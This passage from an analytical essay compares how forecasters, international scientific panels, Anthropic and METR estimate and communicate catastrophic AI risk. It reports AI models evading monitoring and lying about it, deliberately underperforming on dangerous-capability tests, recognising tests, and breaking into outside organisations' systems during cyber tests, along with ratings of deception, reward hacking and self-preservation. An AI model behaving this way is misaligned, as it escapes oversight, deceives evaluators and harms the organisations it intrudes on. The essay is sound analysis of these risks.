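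Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that governments owe people a justification they could reasonably accept before restricting their actions, and that a stranger's hunch does not meet that standard. They preferred policies that would be worthwhile whatever the true probability of catastrophe, such as making society more resilient to attacks.

*Dark Speculation* goes further, arguing that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the events they should apply to. It still proposes making more estimates, but with a better method. One team would write detailed scenarios, and independent insurance specialists would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, in a scenario that specifies the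 street corner and wind direction. This method would help with disasters that people can picture in such detail, but less with the slow loss of human control that many of the concerned forecasters fear.

Forecasters accept much of the criticism of their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues write that most evidence on this kind of forecasting covers periods of up to two years. They also cite research in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat a simple projection of past rates on some questions, but were much less accurate than short-range forecasts. Many of their participants called their own long-range estimates rough.

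The usual defence of these estimates is that officials need them to decide which dangers deserve attention. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that subjective estimates are still important inputs when no objective probability exists. A government that does nothing about AI has also made a judgement about the risk, and a written forecast at least lets critics see and dispute that judgement. This is a strong reply to anyone who would ignore the risk because the estimates are poor, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to act on grounds that do not depend on the estimates.

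The dispute may not matter for some policies. One of the sceptics thought that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing most of humanity, because both were far too high. That reasoning works for precautions with small downsides, but not for one with large downsides, such as delaying a useful technology for ten years, which could easily be justified at 25 per cent but not at 0.12 per cent.

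Comparisons between estimates from the same experts are safer to use than the absolute figures. An expert who exaggerates every danger will probably do so both with and without new safety measures, so the direction of the difference can still be right. In the Delphi study, the estimates for all 24 risks fell when experts assumed such measures, and a minister can give that some weight. But Saeri and colleagues also compare the average estimates with a 10 per cent threshold, which they say many risk frameworks would treat as intolerable. They acknowledge that a small change in the definitions of harm could move individual risks across that threshold.

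## International scientific reports on AI risk

Two international groups of scientists now advise governments on AI without recommending policies. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one for 2027. Its mandate to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists seems to call for mapping their views.

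The two groups overlap. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement between the two texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Who has the last word

The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke compares it with the UN's AI panel. Oweke previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

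| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | More than 30 writers, led by the chair | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | Scientists from many countries |
| Who reviews | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | The panel sets its own procedure | Scientists and governments |
| Who has the last word | The chair | The panel | Governments, on the summary for policymakers |
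| Time between main reports | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the Safety Report, but only on technical points. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also commented on a draft. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate, and Bengio was ultimately responsible for the text.

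Governments gave the UN panel even more freedom. They could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write them. The UN does not review or approve the findings. Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry, but Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

Neither group names dissenters the way the Bank of England's rate-setting committee does. The Safety Report's senior advisers include Hinton, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50 per cent, and Narayanan, who thinks such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was one of the report's writers. Knowing what each of them thought of the section on losing control of AI would be very useful, but the report does not include this.

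The UN panel's members say they are in "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous", and that no member necessarily endorses every point. Readers can therefore tell that some members disagreed, but not who, about what or why. Britain's nuclear waste committee also left its dissenters unnamed, but it printed their reasons.

### The Safety Report on loss of control

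Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never become capable enough to cause a loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions, and the table gives some of the evidence they discuss for each.

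| Question | Reason for concern | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be capable of escaping control? | After researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated monitoring and made false statements about it | Agents lose track of long tasks and cannot reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers |
| Will it tend to act against people's intentions? | An agent learned to collect a coin that was always in one place, and still went there after researchers moved the coin | It is unclear whether such failures foreshadow more harmful ones |
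| Will people deploy it where it could do great damage? | Competition gives companies a reason to spend less on safeguards | Companies can restrict what an AI system has access to and keep it out of power grids and banks |

This is a partial map of the disagreement, which shows readers what questions divide the experts and helps them work out what to watch for. Someone who is calm because agents cannot yet work alone for long should worry more as agents improve, while someone who relies on monitoring should care more about whether models can evade it. But unlike the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration, Bengio and colleagues don't say how opinion divides on each question or what evidence would change anyone's mind.

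The executive summary leaves out experts' disagreement about the danger from future systems. It states, "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", and adds that these systems are improving. A minister who reads only the summary gets a verdict, and would have to read to page 76 to learn of the disagreement.

The verdict was reasonable given the evidence available in December 2025, the report's cutoff for evidence. Experts disagree about what level of capability an AI system would need to escape control, but that alone doesn't undermine the verdict, because it is possible to tell that current systems fall short of that level without knowing exactly where it is.

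The tests do need to be reliable, though, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they are. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The verdict therefore assumes that the models were not concealing much of their ability. The summary mentions that dangerous capabilities could go undetected, but it does not present this assumption as a condition of the verdict.

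The section on jobs is closer to a map in Stirling's sense. Some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment, and others expect it to cut wages and employment sharply. Bengio and colleagues explain that who is right depends partly on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Readers can judge those two points for themselves and see which conclusion follows.

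### Scenarios, forecasts and gaps

The Safety Report uses four scenarios for the pace of AI progress, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of human support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
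| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotics, with fewer discoveries after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

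Bengio and colleagues explain how each scenario could happen. Progress might stall, for example, because larger models bring smaller gains or because investors withdraw. The researchers call all four scenarios plausible and say there is little agreement about which is most likely.

They do not use the scenarios in the section on loss of control, where these would be most useful. The verdict that AI lacks the necessary capabilities could well still be true in 2030 if progress stalls, but probably won't be if it accelerates. The Forecasting Research Institute later made this connection by asking experts for separate probabilities of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress.

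The same institute helped with the Safety Report's own forecasts, which concern capabilities. Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study of whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Rather than an average, they report that the median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

Some of the forecasts went out of date within months. Experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 55 per cent by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a score of 88 per cent on FrontierMath. Bengio and colleagues also calculated that, on current trends, AI could do software tasks lasting several hours by 2027, and a model had reached 3.1 hours by spring 2026.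 The first of the four scenarios therefore deserves less weight now than the Safety Report's even-handed presentation suggests.

Bengio and colleagues also list gaps in the evidence for each risk. On loss of control, they say that researchers lack detailed threat models, which are descriptions of how an AI system could contribute to serious harm. Researchers also find it hard to say how dangerous a model would have to be to justify compulsory precautions, and they don't fully understand how different capabilities combine. Researchers can use such a list to decide what to study next. It would be more useful to ministers if it also explained how filling each gap could change the conclusion. Britain's GM science panel came closer to this by asking whether each gap mattered.

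### The evidence dilemma

AI changes faster than researchers can study it, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments place extra duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which these rules do not count. A government that waited would have avoided this mistake but had no rule in the meantime.

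The UN panel's version of the dilemma mentions only that waiting for evidence may leave it too late to act. That makes early action look safer than it is. The Safety Report's version is fairer, although it does not say how a government should choose between the risk of acting too early and the risk of acting too late. Saying so would amount to recommending a policy.

A review published in October 2026 shows how long the evidence can take. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to assess the risk of loss of control, but nobody had systematically checked how good the evidence for it was. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, did so for 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. By the time the review came out, those systems were about 15 months old. The UN panel reports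 that the length of software tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, the length grows over 15 months by a factor of:

2^(15/7) ≈ 4 if it doubles every seven months

2^(15/4) ≈ 13 if it doubles every four months

### How good the evidence on loss of control is

Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence of eight properties that could lead an AI system to escape control. For each study, three team members separately judged whether the test measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. They rated a study "speculative" if it had a serious fault in any of these three areas. If its weaknesses were mostly moderate, they rated the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the result. If the study was mostly sound, they used "highly"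 instead of "weakly".

| Property | Rating |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well through loopholes) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, self-preservation, persuasion, learning the wrong goal | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing about itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other computers) | Speculative |

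They rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", even though they chose studies partly by how influential they were, which probably favoured striking results. Three of the six, including Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, so they had no obvious motive to find the evidence weak.

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to mean that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious limitations. They say explicitly that the label is not a probability, though most people would take it to mean "unlikely". Similarly, a doctor could have only weak evidence of a disease because the right test does not exist, and the patient could still be very ill.

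The right test for the most dangerous properties may never exist. Researchers could show convincingly that an AI system can copy itself across the internet and resist removal only by letting it try, which no responsible researcher would do. The rating could therefore stay at "weakly plausible" however dangerous AI became. Uuk and colleagues recognise this limit and advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. They recommend more investment in testing rather than alarm or dismissal.

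Uuk and colleagues' rating for situational awareness seems to contradict the Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues say that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The difference is partly one of definition. Uuk and colleagues wanted evidence that a model knows facts about itself and has not just memorised them, whereas Bengio and colleagues count any output that shows the model has recognised a test. The second definition is more useful for deciding whether to trust a safety test, because a model that recognises the test can behave differently whether or not it has any deeper self-knowledge. Uuk and colleagues also found that stricter scoring would change their rating to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

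### How much disagreement the UN panel documents

The executive summary of the UN panel's preliminary report mentions no question on which experts disagree. The panel warns there that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, but does not add that many experts think a catastrophic loss of control is implausible. Given the panel's mandate, this is a serious omission from the part of the report that busy officials are most likely to read.

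The panel does report conflicting evidence on jobs later, but interprets it too quickly. In the United States, employment fell by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel takes this as evidence that AI has different results in countries with different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues cite a national American study that, like the Danish one, found no effect on overall employment. The two findings may differ because one covers young workers in particular jobs and the other a much wider group. As with the energy studies, the first step should be to check whether the figures measure the same thing.

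The panel members sometimes go beyond describing evidence. They come close to making a recommendation when they write that "proactive investment is needed" to make AI work for more of the world's languages and cultures. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes Ressa as saying that the risks to societies, security and "our species" are too high, which is a judgement about how much risk to accept rather than a scientific finding.

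The panel handled disagreement somewhat better in a September 2026 brief. It covers the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's page on *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and offers governments options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It also reports that some experts think human extinction is plausible and others think it is highly unlikely.

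The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is more dramatic. In it, Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it all "came together in a real system". The panel adds that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". This is less of a reversal of the Safety Report's verdict seven months earlier than it sounds, because the two define loss of control differently. For the Safety Report, control is lost only if getting it back is extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop OpenAI's agents. The UN panel's definition requires only that people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

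Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the brief's framing. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They see the incident as a company's failure of security and oversight, and think governments should respond by making companies liable for the harm, which would not require settling whether AI might cause human extinction.

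They are right that a brief on this incident should give the company's conduct as much attention as the model's. The panel calls overlooked cybersecurity the "default interpretation", but then describes the agents' behaviour as the graver concern. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless and also train a model that pursues goals nobody intended. Liability works badly for the largest harms because, as the brief points out, a single company could not pay for them.

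### What the climate panel left out in 2007

A scientific panel can also mislead by leaving out what its members cannot agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending largely on emissions. That range excluded any future rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had shown some glaciers speeding up, but models could not reproduce this, and scientists did not agree on how large the effect might become.

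The IPCC disclosed the omission next to the figures. It added that the upper figures would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in proportion to temperature, and that it could not give an upper limit. But the caveat was easy to miss, and a reader who saw only the new top figure of 59 centimetres could conclude that the outlook had improved since the 2001 report, whose range went up to 88. Later in 2007, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that policymakers also needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus leaves out.

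In 2013 the IPCC included faster ice flow in its main range for sea-level rise. In 2021 it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It said separately that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres if the ice sheets proved unstable, though it had low confidence in that figure. A council planning a seaside car park can use the likely range, while the designers of a coastal nuclear power station can prepare for two metres.

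The AI reports have a different gap. They describe the extreme outcome, human extinction, but have no reliable range to set beside it, and a loss of control is much harder to define than two metres of sea-level rise. They could still tie that outcome to particular conditions, as the IPCC did with its extreme figure. For loss of control, they could state which of the OECD's four scenarios would make it possible and how badly monitoring would have to fail.

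## AI developers' risk ratings and their outside reviewers

The scientists who write the international reports can leave a disagreement open because they don't have to decide whether a particular AI model goes on sale, as the company that built it does. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, explains at length how it assesses the risk and ends with a verdict.

Anthropic published the first edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) in February 2026. It covers all the company's models, including any that only its own staff use, and considers four threats. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

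| Threat | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages a powerful organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and upsets the balance of power | Very low |
| People with few resources obtain known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups develop new chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

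For each threat, Anthropic's staff described a threat model, reported what tests and everyday use had shown about the AI models, and listed the safeguards. They then chose a phrase to describe the remaining risk.

Anthropic concluded from the four ratings that its work to date passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because it keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things, such as making safety measures practical and informing the world about AI. Nobody can check this conclusion from the ratings alone, because "very low" could reasonably describe either a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the first chance would amount to 800,000 expected deaths and the second to 800, so the benefits would have to be a thousand times larger to outweigh the first. Anthropic also chose which benefits to count, although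 people outside the company would bear most of the harm.

### The rating for automated research

Anthropic thought automated research could do more damage than any of the other threats. It could give one country an overwhelming lead in weapons and surveillance, or AI systems with dangerous goals could exploit the new technology. Automated research could also speed up AI development so much that all the other risks arrived sooner. The company had no agreed probability for any of these outcomes. It rated the risk "very low" because it believed that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to do all the work of the company's researchers.

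The staff tested this belief on AI research, the field they know best, using an entry-level researcher as the standard. A model that cannot replace the most junior researchers presumably cannot replace all researchers.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| Improving machine-learning code | At or near the top score on most tasks |
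| Small research projects | Scored 0.613, where a score above 0.6 means the test can no longer rule out entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady for a year, with low confidence |

The two tests closest to real research no longer offered reassurance, because the model was near the top of the scale on one and had passed the cut-off on the other. That left the survey as the main evidence. In it, staff judged whether, with better tools, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They explained that it could not manage vague, week-long tasks and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These are informative observations from people who used the model every day, but their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged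 from 30 to 700 per cent, so they were probably not all measuring the same thing.

### What METR found in the survey

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined this part of the assessment with access to some unpublished material. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it, which is an unusual kind of published dissent.

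One of their main objections was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45 per cent. If all 16 staff had thought the chance was 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

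METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The reviewers also saw two lesser problems, the small number of respondents and the framing, which included a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

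The reported result was also slightly wrong. Five of the 16 had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR wrote in a summary of its original review that Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one. The reviewers expected Anthropic to correct the error.

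Nearly a third of the staff initially gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up only with them. Both facts matter more than the one missing answer, which makes little difference. Some of those who ticked "unlikely" may have misread the question too, but nobody asked them. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, although it had only summaries of them.

METR's most important objection was that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing the researchers. Progress could be far faster if AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

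The reviewers agreed with the rating largely because of other evidence. They had tested the model themselves, and it had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. In February, Anthropic could not yet have had the evidence from public use. The rating was probably right, but the company had weaker grounds for it than the words "very low" suggest. The review also shows readers which assumption to watch, which is that AI will not greatly accelerate research before it can do all of the research itself.

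METR started its review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover.

### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) first used the phrase "very low, but not fully negligible" for sabotage risk in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It later renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Roughly, a misaligned model acts in ways its developers would clearly object to, and not merely by mistake.

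| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in a summary, which Anthropic corrected to "very low" |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

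With the April rating, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors created significant risks at that level of capability, but said the same standard would be inadequate for stronger models. The June correction, which Anthropic (2026) lists in a change log, lasted only until the August rating.

Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic raised its risk rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, said in a close reading titled *Anthropic Risk Report* that the individual claims still pointed to "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

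That is a good reason to raise a rating. Suppose the safety argument, if sound, puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and that if the argument is wrong the chance is 1 in 100. Someone with a 1 per cent doubt about the argument should put the overall chance at:

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 9,100

With a 10 per cent doubt, it becomes:

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 1,000

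The argument is the same in both cases, but the risk is nine times higher. Greater uncertainty about the Reactor Safety Study's figures similarly raised the average risk.

The August argument may be more fragile than it looks. The second edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chain of eight main claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic concedes many of the later claims fail if the first is false. The company estimates the danger by multiplying the chance of each kind of misalignment by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm safeguards would not prevent. Multiplying small numbers is reassuring only if one mistake can't affect all of them. Reactor engineers had the same problem with two pumps in one room, where a single flood could disable both.

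Without numbers, a reader can't tell how big the step from "very low" to "low" is. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They had all approved the phrase, but their figures ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. Anthropic's phrases also don't specify a time period, which matters because a very low risk per month could be substantial over ten years.

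In its February report, Anthropic called the risk from automated research "low" in one passage and "very low" a couple of pages later. This has already caused confusion. ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), said that the rating for automated research "stays at 'low'", although the rating in the February table was "very low". The direction of a change in rating is informative when Anthropic explains the reason for it, as it did for misalignment, but the words alone are too imprecise to compare one report with the next.

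### The 2026 incidents as a test

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate case in which its testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all these tests the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal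 for this kind of testing.

None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't prove that "very low" was wrong. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't prove it was right either, because even an event with a 1 in 10 chance usually doesn't happen. But the incidents are evidence about how the models behave and whether staff would notice a problem, and the ratings depended on beliefs about both.

The fourth incident is the most awkward for the February rating. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a real system. Anthropic did not know this when it published its assessment of the model a month later, and found out only in August. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the case, which came to light while staff were gathering material for METR. Mowshowitz asks how sure the company can be that it would notice something worse.

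Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is good evidence that Anthropic had not missed many, though it partly depends on one Claude model's judgement of other Claude models.

Anthropic had been better informed about the models' behaviour. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier documents but had not foreseen that a badly configured test would give the models real targets. Anthropic was most concerned about an incident with Mythos 5, because the model still took offensive actions when researchers replayed the case with clearer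 signs that it was not a simulation.

These incidents can't easily be turned into a single probability for "Claude models". Three in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while nine in 43 runs is 21 per cent. The tasks, the access to the internet and the definition of an incident all differed, as the sites and methods did in the energy studies.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters. The reliability of a rating that takes account of safeguards depends on whether the company knows if they are working.

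### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's objection about acceleration became important within months. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

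In its public assessment in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that an overall speedup of more than two "seems plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

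The estimate of 1.97 was below 2, but readers would have learned more from being told that it was about two, that it could easily be off in either direction, and that the threshold was two. The town council considering a flood barrier needed the same kind of information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

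On the same day, METR published a broader study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

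The Associated Press, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), introduced the finding as "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes the central estimate, but it shows how easily news coverage can reduce a range to one number.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it in a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That week Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy makes a full outside review compulsory only once the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, and only if the public version of the assessment omits important information.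 The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic briefs on its risk assessments, can also require a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August assessment.

### Other developers and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reach verdicts, but mostly about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic combines these two judgments into a phrase describing the overall risk. The table compares the companies' frameworks with a European code of practice and a California law, and gives the date of each version.

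| Document | Who judges the risk | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy (July 2026) | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | A redacted assessment every three to six months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Company leaders, after advice from an internal safety group | Test results and a summary of safeguards with new models |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The company's own governance bodies | Summaries of results for its main models |
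| EU code of practice (July 2025) | The developer, against criteria it sets in advance | Summaries where necessary; the EU's AI Office gets the full reasoning |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The law requires an assessment but no finding that the risk is acceptable | The developer's framework and a summary of each assessment |

The companies set different thresholds for AI self-improvement. One of OpenAI's tests for its highest level, "Critical", is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. A company that had tripled its pace would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's on this measure. Google DeepMind's framework refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, which leaves more to judgement.

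They also differ on the burden of proof. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because the company could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. Under that rule, uncertainty counts against release. In its February survey, Anthropic asked whether a dangerous capability was more likely than not, so a respondent could have considerable doubt and still give an answer that counted as reassuring. Anthropic had applied the stricter rule to an earlier model, Opus 4, giving it stronger protections against weapons misuse because the company could no longer rule out that they were needed.

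Developers can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the European AI Act. The code requires them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. They must define acceptable risk before they assess the model, justify the definition, leave a margin for error and hold back a model that fails. A company could attach a map of disagreement among its scientists, but the map alone would not be enough.

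SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk and summarise the results when they release a new model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer could meet these duties by publishing several conclusions and the reasons for each. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That gives companies a reason to be careful, but perhaps also to be vague, since "very low" is much harder to prove false than "below 1 in 10,000".

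The law also sets a much lower bar for a catastrophe, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and handles the legal definition in separate documents, so its "very low" rating does not apply to the risk of a disaster that kills 60 people.

### A verdict from an interested party

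The best argument for a rating is that somebody has to take responsibility for releasing a model. A company that published only the arguments on each side could release any model and later cite whichever argument had predicted the outcome. Anthropic can't do that with Opus 4.6 because it called the risk very low in February. Critics can compare that rating with the January incident and ask what Anthropic would have written had it known about the incident.

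Developers can also limit a model to certain users or keep it for internal use. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the US government in 2026 asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it, and had already told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, though its staff use it heavily. To choose among these options, decision-makers need to know which risks depend on wide public access and which exist as soon as employees start using a model, and one overall rating doesn't separate the two.

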